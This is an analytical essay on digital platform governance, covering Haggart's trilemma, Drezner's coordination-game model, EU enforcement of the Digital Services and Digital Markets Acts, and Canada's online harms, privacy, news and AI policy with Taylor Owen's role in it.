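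Haggart uses the trilemma to sort proposals. He sees Facebook's Oversight Board as global governance without democracy, since the societies affected have no say in who sits on it. Britain's 2019 white paper on online harms proposed putting a regulator under a national parliament, which satisfies democracy and sovereignty but doesn't address relations with other countries. Haggart prefers the approach French President Emmanuel Macron described in a 2018 speech. Democracies would make their own rules and agree on a small set of common ones to manage the effects on each other. They would not give authoritarian governments the same standing.

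Haggart also appeals to the post-war order in support of this remedy, but he draws a different lesson from it than Owen does. He emphasises that the Bretton Woods system encouraged trade while letting each country protect its own social arrangements. He wants national systems for governing platforms to work together without becoming identical. He asks whether governments should break companies up by country, so that Facebook Canada would be independent of Facebook Europe.

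Haggart calls this an impossibility theorem, but he offers no formal proof, and the claim depends largely on the words "in full", because countries routinely give up a little sovereignty for a little coordination. His argument is strongest for speech, where democracies disagree about basic values, and there he and Owen largely agree. It is a bigger problem for the policies that Owen wants countries to enforce jointly, such as algorithmic accountability. Democratic accountability is one of the two aims of Owen's paper, but citizens could not vote out a joint enforcer that held power over them, and Owen doesn't say to whom it would answer.

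### Drezner's coordination game

Daniel Drezner, an American scholar of international politics, doubts that governments will cooperate enough to face Haggart's problem. In *Why Global Platform Governance Is a Sham*, he expects a few token agreements with no means of enforcement, which countries will mostly ignore while real regulation remains national.

Drezner first argued in a 2007 book that global governance depends on the preferences of the powers with the largest markets. Companies want access to those markets and prefer uniform rules, so they tend to spread those markets' standards. When the large powers agree, they can make a standard effective and push smaller countries to follow, as the G7 did with rules against money laundering. When they disagree, Drezner expects global governance to exist in name only.

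Drezner describes the bargaining between governments as a coordination game in which both sides gain from adopting the same standard, but each would prefer its own. He gives no figures, so the payoffs below are invented. Countries A and B begin with different rules.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's standard | 3 | 2 |
| Both use B's standard | 2 | 3 |
| Each keeps its own | 1 | 1 |

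The country that switches also incurs an adjustment cost, *c*, for changing its laws and overcoming opposition at home. If A refuses to move, B gets 2 − *c* by switching and 1 by staying put, so B switches only if *c* is below 1.

With *c* = 0.5, B is better off switching, which gives it 1.5 and A 3. But A would get only 1.5 if it switched instead, so each country has a reason to write its rules early and wait for the other to give in. If both wait, each stays at 1.

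With *c* = 3.5, switching would leave B with −1.5, so it keeps its own rules. The same holds for A. Drezner gives the example of electrical sockets. Travellers would love a single design, but no country will rewire itself so that they can travel without an adapter.

Side payments can make some of these deals possible. A gains 2 when B switches, so it could offer B up to 2, perhaps as trade concessions or help in paying for a regulator. B needs more than *c* − 1 to accept. At *c* = 2, a payment of 1.5 leaves each country with 1.5 instead of 1. With side payments, the countries can agree at any cost below 3, rather than only at costs below 1. At *c* = 3.5, B would need more than 2.5 and A would pay at most 2, so no payment satisfies both.

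Threats can also affect B's choice. If A can impose a loss of *t* on B, such as through a tariff, for keeping its own rules, B compares 2 − *c* from switching with 1 − *t* from keeping them. At *c* = 3.5, B would switch if the loss were greater than 2.5, though it would be worse off than before the threat.

Drezner thinks such costs are prohibitively high for online speech. American constitutional law protects much speech that other countries restrict, and China forbids content such as "smearing national heroes and martyrs". He believes several trends have made agreement less likely since 2007. China's market has grown, more governments have become authoritarian, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance damaged trust between allies. The platforms have also grown rich enough to fight regulation and to hire experts governments cannot afford.

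Owen has a good reply to the objection about speech, because he never asked countries to share a standard for it. Disclosure of political advertising is closer to the case of *c* = 0.5, because a country can adopt another country's disclosure format without changing what its citizens may say. Drezner's examples concern content moderation far more than competition or data, and they don't show that costs are prohibitive in those two areas.

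His point about lobbying does apply to competition, however. A US House investigation identified market power as a problem in 2020, and bipartisan antitrust bills passed committee. They then stalled under intense lobbying, according to Columbia World Projects' *Digital Platform Governance at a Crossroads* (2026). Political resistance to change, rather than concern about speech, kept the platforms' home country from joining even the parts of Owen's agenda that looked easier to share.

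### Europe acts alone

Drezner allows for an exception when one market is large enough and wants high standards. Companies may then adopt its rules worldwide without any international bargain. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on products sold elsewhere. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research, hoped for something similar in November 2021, when she told members of the European Parliament that their planned law could be a "global gold standard" (DW, *Facebook whistleblower to EU*, 2021).

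The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to the public, with the heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, adopted the same year, sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", the companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover under the Digital Services Act, and up to 10 per cent for a first offence under the Digital Markets Act.

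In one respect, the Digital Services Act solves a problem that Owen left open. It sets common procedures, such as how users report illegal posts and appeal against removals, while EU and national laws still define what is illegal. Germany can ban Holocaust denial without requiring every other member state to do the same.

The EU is also the best evidence for Owen's claim about combined markets. None of its 27 members, acting alone, could have imposed these duties on Google or Meta. But they pooled their markets through a parliament, a court and an executive that can issue fines, institutions that took decades to build. The grand committee had no such institutions, and Fay's board would have relied only on peer pressure.

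Enforcement began slowly, and the Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users either let it combine their personal data for advertising or pay for a subscription. The Meta case directly concerned the business model that Owen blames, though the fine was far below the legal maximum. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

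Companies did not extend the European rules to everyone. Apple opened iPhones to rival app stores in the EU in 2024 but kept them closed in most other countries. It opened them in Japan in December 2025, after Japan passed its own competition law. This looks less like the Brussels effect than the coordination Owen describes, in which each country has to legislate but can build on another's example. It also weakens Haggart's complaint that the EU acts as a "regulatory superpower" and sets standards for smaller countries that have no say in them, since the Digital Markets Act did not apply to iPhone users in Canada.

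The US government treated the laws as attacks on American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations, and that August he threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports. In December, after the fine against X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. In the game's terms, the US government was raising *t*. The Commission nevertheless opened another investigation of X in January 2026, over sexualised images made with its chatbot, Grok.

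This dispute supports Drezner's view that the large powers will not agree on global rules. It does not show that regulation without such agreement is a sham, because the European laws bind companies and carry penalties. But it does cast doubt on Owen's estimates of risk. Two of the three charges against X concerned advertising transparency and access for researchers, which Owen had rated as low-risk policies suited to international coordination. These policies were technically simple, but enforcing them helped set off a conflict between governments. The EU could withstand the resulting pressure because its market is large, an advantage Canada lacked when Washington objected to its digital services tax.

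## What Canada adopted, and how Owen extended the framework to AI

Canada attempted most of the main policies in Owen's 2019 table over the next seven years, and Owen advised the federal government for part of that time. The country's record is therefore a fair test of his risk ratings. Few Canadian measures exactly match a single entry in his table, so the last column below gives the rating of the closest entry.

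| Measure | Date | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Owen's 2019 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online harms: Bill C-63 | Introduced February 2024 | Died in January 2025 | High (content moderation, liability) |
| Online harms: Bill C-34 | Introduced 10 June 2026 | Before a House of Commons committee | High (content moderation, liability) |
| Privacy and AI: Bill C-27 | Introduced June 2022 | Died in January 2025 | High (data rights, algorithmic accountability) |
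| Privacy: Bill C-36 | Introduced 15 June 2026 | Under study in Parliament | High (data rights) |
| Payments for news: Bill C-18 | Passed June 2023 | Google agreed to pay; Meta blocked news | Low (civic journalism) |
| Competition Act reforms | Passed 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Took effect in stages | Moderate (mergers, antitrust) |
| Digital services tax | Passed June 2024 | Withdrawn in June 2025 | Low (fair taxation) |

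The high ratings hold up, since none of those bills has yet become law. The low ratings do not.

### Tax, news and competition

The digital services tax was a 3 per cent charge on the revenue the largest companies earned from Canadian users through advertising, social media, online marketplaces and the sale of data. It applied to revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later the Department of Finance announced that Canada would rescind it so that the talks could resume, and the government included the formal repeal in its next budget bill.

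Owen had placed fair taxation among the policies that countries should carry out jointly, and the episode supports him on that point. Canada had waited years for a multilateral agreement through the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, and acted alone when none came. But the tax was never low-risk, because Canada could not keep it without such an agreement.

Public money for reporters might have carried the low risk Owen expected, but Parliament tried to make two American companies, Meta and Google, pay instead. Bill C-18, the Online News Act, required the largest platforms to bargain with publishers over payment. Meta avoided this by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada starting in August 2023. Google agreed that November to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and in return did not have to bargain with each publisher.

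The competition reforms went more smoothly. In 2022 Parliament allowed penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for abusing a dominant position. In December 2023 it abolished a defence that had allowed harmful mergers if they cut costs enough, and in June 2024 it told the Competition Tribunal to presume harm when a merger raises concentration above set thresholds. These rules also apply to grocers and telephone companies, and the 2023 changes were part of an act on housing and grocery prices. In November 2024 the Competition Bureau asked the tribunal to order Google to sell two advertising tools.

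Owen's ratings seem to follow legal difficulty. In Canada it mattered more who would have to pay and whether Washington would defend them.

### Online harms and privacy

Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, would have given platforms a duty to act responsibly and a duty to protect children, with a new regulator to enforce both. It would also have changed criminal and hate-speech law. Owen (2026) writes in *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act* that those changes drew most of the objections. The government agreed in December 2024 to split them off from the bill. A month later it prorogued Parliament, which ended the session, and the bill died.

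Its successor, Bill C-34 or the Safe Social Media Act, repeats much of the platform section, according to OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026). OpenMedia, a digital rights group, warns that the bill could also reach cloud storage, gaming and message boards. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reported that the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By 5 December one day of testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister, Marc Miller, can decide which amendments pass.

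Privacy reform has taken longer. Bill C-36 is the third attempt in six years to replace the private-sector privacy law (Fasken, *Bill C-36*, 2026). The second, Bill C-27, combined a privacy act, a tribunal to go with it, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. C-36 brings back only the privacy legislation, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In 2019, Owen rated the risk of data rights as high in his table but not in his text, and the high rating was right.

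The new bill would require meaningful consent, give people a right to request deletion of their data, and make companies disclose their use of automated systems for significant decisions. The Government of Canada (2026) says the most serious offences could bring fines of C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. The same commission would enforce privacy and online safety, which is close to the coordination across government that Owen wanted in 2019. Morin (2026) reported on 1 December in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l’étude* that the Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but objects that the privacy commissioner would answer only to the government.

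### The report to the AI task force

In autumn 2025 the government gave a 28-person task force 30 days to advise it on a national AI strategy. It asked Owen to cover safe AI and public trust. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* (2026), written with Helen Hayes of his centre and dated 22 January, groups the recommendations under three priorities.

The first is citizen safety. A Digital Safety Commission would be able to demand data, audit algorithms and penalise companies. AI providers would have to assess and reduce risks to the public before and after releasing a system. Products that children use would need child-impact assessments and private default settings, and chatbots would need a procedure for users in crisis.

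Under information ecosystem integrity, Owen wants labels and watermarks on AI-generated material, disclosure of training data, and secure access to company data for researchers. He also wants support for reliable journalism, partly by adapting existing schemes such as the Online News Act. He admits that policy in this area is less developed.

The third priority, democratic legitimacy, is about what citizens can do for themselves. They could move or delete their data, get a human to review an important automated decision, and complain to an ombudsperson. Citizens' assemblies and advisory councils would give them a say in policy.

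Owen would do most of this by reviving two dead bills. An amended Online Harms Act would cover AI services, and an amended Consumer Privacy Protection Act, the privacy part of C-27, would contain the rules on labels and data. He accepts that Canada may later need a separate AI law. He later told MPs that Canada "does not need sweeping new AI legislation" and that both bills had cross-party support and "could be revived quickly", according to the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Science and Research*. He was right about the speed, since the government introduced successors to both within five months of his report. His claim of cross-party support is harder to reconcile with the fact that neither bill reached a final vote in the House of Commons.

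He also criticised the process he had taken part in. He told the committee that the task force had few experts on governance or privacy, and that he would probably have designed it differently.

The report keeps much of the 2019 agenda, including independent regulation, access for researchers and support for news, but it omits tax and most competition policy. Owen still supports data portability and interoperability, and wants the Competition Bureau to share information with other regulators, but he proposes nothing on mergers or breaking up companies. A plan built on a safety bill and a privacy bill leaves little room for tax or competition policy, yet Owen had argued in 2019 that no partial set of policies could fix a structural problem.

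### From hosting content to producing it

Owen again attributes the harm to structural causes, arguing that corporate and economic incentives shape how companies design and release AI systems, and that the public has little control over them. He now also cites studies of particular harms, such as chatbots that respond badly to people in a mental health crisis, which the introduction to the 2019 collection did not do.

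The case against self-regulation carries over to AI most easily. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had earlier flagged the shooter's conversations with its chatbot, and some employees had argued for referring the case, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold. Owen points out that no Canadian authority had standing to ask why. The company had written the rule and judged its own compliance, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper.

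Owen's argument about profit incentives needs more work, because not every chatbot makes money from attention. A company that charges a flat subscription fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it may have no reason to prolong a conversation. It does have a reason to make customers feel attached, because attached customers keep paying. The argument therefore fits companion chatbots better than tools for drafting office memos, and it applies more strongly to any chatbot funded by advertising.

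The monopoly argument also changes, since a chatbot is useful even to someone who knows no other users. Large companies still have advantages in data and computing power, and a chatbot that remembers years of conversations is hard to leave. Portability for chatbots would mean moving that memory to a rival. Owen's proposal to let users move their list of friends matters mainly on social media.

Owen identifies the largest difference between social media and chatbots, which is how harm arises. He writes that harm on social media comes mostly from distributing existing content to someone it should not reach, whereas a chatbot generates the content itself, in a private exchange that "simulates intimacy and trust".

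This makes responsibility simpler in one way, because a chatbot's reply has no other author to blame. But the user may have worked hard to provoke the reply, so courts and regulators will still have to decide what precautions were reasonable.

Detection is harder with chatbots than on a public feed, where other users can report a post and researchers can count how often it appears. Only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, which makes it similar to the closed messaging groups Owen worried about in 2019. Requiring companies to give those conversations to the state would create a new privacy problem. Owen proposes that companies tell the regulator when their systems flagged something, what threshold they applied and when they chose not to act, without sharing what the user wrote. That would have revealed the company's decision in the Tumbler Ridge case to the regulator, though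 perhaps not in time to change it.

Owen's view of what to regulate shifted between January and June. In January he wanted providers to remove certain illegal content and update their models. In June he wrote that the law should "regulate the harness, not the model" and leave research and model development alone. By "harness" he meant the consumer product built around a model. This position addresses the complaint that regulation would hold back a new technology. But some dangerous model behaviour comes from training, and a company told to prevent it may have to change the model anyway.

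### What Bill C-34 requires

The bill sets separate duties for chatbots, as Owen had recommended two days before its introduction. The table is based on the Government of Canada's official summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*.

| Duty | Social media services | AI chatbot services |
|---|---|---|
| Protect children | Safer design; planned minimum age of 16 for accounts, with possible exemptions | Safer design |
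| Act responsibly | Reduce exposure to seven kinds of harmful content; label synthetic content; let users flag posts and block others | Reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour; take emergency measures in a crisis |
| Make content inaccessible | Sexual content that victimises children; intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | None |
| Report publicly | Digital safety plan | Digital safety plan |

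The bill covers much of Owen's first priority, including the crisis measures and the independent regulator. It also requires social media services to label synthetic content, though Owen had suggested putting labels in privacy law. The government's summary mentions neither an ombudsperson nor data access for outside researchers.

The safety plans are also a form of co-regulation, since companies write them and the new commission assesses them. Owen rejected most co-regulation in 2019, but he supports this framework, so he now seems to accept co-regulation when a regulator can audit and fine companies.

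Owen had advised a pause rather than a ban for children, under which a platform would lose its users under 16 until it proved that its product was safe for them, for instance by turning off autoplay and infinite scroll for minors. The government chose a similar policy, and Owen approved, according to McGill University's *Taylor Owen on Canada's Conditional Approach to Online Safety* (2026). He called the age restriction "the stick" that would make companies redesign their products, and cited a poll by McGill's own Media Ecosystem Observatory that found 84 per cent public support for a design-based approach. McGill University's *Taylor Owen on the Safe Social Media Act and AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that on CBC radio he welcomed fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue but thought the regulator's design still needed work.

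Whether the restriction works as a pause depends on details the bill leaves open. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the heritage committee on 1 December that the exemption has no criteria and that the commission meant to grant it does not yet exist. He counted 50 key decisions the bill leaves for later, 19 for cabinet and 31 for the commission. Geist supports the duties on platforms but would remove the ban. He would write the safety standards into the law first and restrict young people's access only on platforms that fail them.

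That would keep Owen's incentive but drop the period in which every platform, however safe, faces the restriction. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, suggested the smaller change of delaying the age limit until the commission can assess safety plans.

Age checks are another difficulty. Owen wanted Parliament to prohibit companies from demanding photo identification, and to protect young people's data before or alongside the new law. MediaPolicy.ca expects platforms to clear most adults based on their account history, while people who look close to 16 will have to show identification or submit to a face scan. Owen also warned against broad exceptions for parental consent, because children easily get around them and because they don't protect children in unsafe homes. That advice carries a legal risk. France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a similar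 law in August 2026, partly because parents had no say, as Geist told MPs. The ruling does not bind Canadian courts, but opponents could cite it.

### Too far, or not far enough

Civil liberties groups object to more than the age limit. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) agrees that technology companies need to be more transparent and accountable but calls the bill "a blank check for federal power". The Justice Centre (2026), a legal advocacy group in Calgary, argues that vague duties on harmful content and chatbots will lead companies to censor too much. Schuler reported in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that OpenMedia asked the committee to strengthen the commission's independence and to make companies protect users' rights in their safety plans.

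Conservative MPs have concentrated on hate speech and want the bill to use the stricter definition from criminal law. The bill requires platforms to reduce the risk that users see hateful posts, not to remove them, and Owen asked the MPs, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" His question is a good reply to anyone who treats algorithmic recommendation as a right, but it doesn't address Docquir's older worry that a company facing a large fine will delete lawful posts to be safe.

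Others want the bill to go further. The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. Laidlaw wants the law to explicitly require safety plans to address addictive design and recommender systems. Her amendment would bring the bill closer to Owen's diagnosis because it would name the features he has blamed since 2019, which the current text leaves to later regulations.

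### How much was Owen's doing

Owen's access to government is well documented. In 2022 he was one of twelve members of the expert advisory group on online safety, along with Laidlaw and his co-editor Heidi Tworek. The government reconvened the group from March to May 2026, and Owen writes that he has served on it under the current and previous governments. He also testified on the Online News Act in November 2022 and sat on the AI task force. None of these roles concerned the digital services tax or the competition reforms.

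It is harder to show that his advice changed a law. The summaries of the 2022 sessions do not attribute views to individual members. The duties in his 2026 report came largely from C-63, so their return in C-34 may only mean that Owen and the government both worked from that earlier bill. His memo recommending a pause appeared on 8 June, two days before the government introduced C-34, and the government is unlikely to have redesigned the bill in that time. If he influenced the bill's design, he did so earlier, through the advisory group or in private.

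Other causes explain much of the legislation. Australia had already made platforms pay for news when Canada wrote C-18, and its under-16 ban took effect six months before C-34. Grocery prices helped drive the competition reforms. The Tumbler Ridge shooting gave the government an urgent reason to regulate chatbots weeks after Owen had recommended it, and Miller cited the shooting when he defended the bill in committee. The decision not to revive the AI act also predates Owen's report, because the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said in June 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulation.

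Owen's influence may be clearest in the consultations. The government lists citizens' assemblies on protecting young people online among the sources that informed C-34, and Owen's centre ran a Youth Assembly on Digital Rights and Safety. The government has promised to publish summaries of the advisory group's 2026 sessions, which could show whether the group discussed the conditional age limit before it appeared in the bill.
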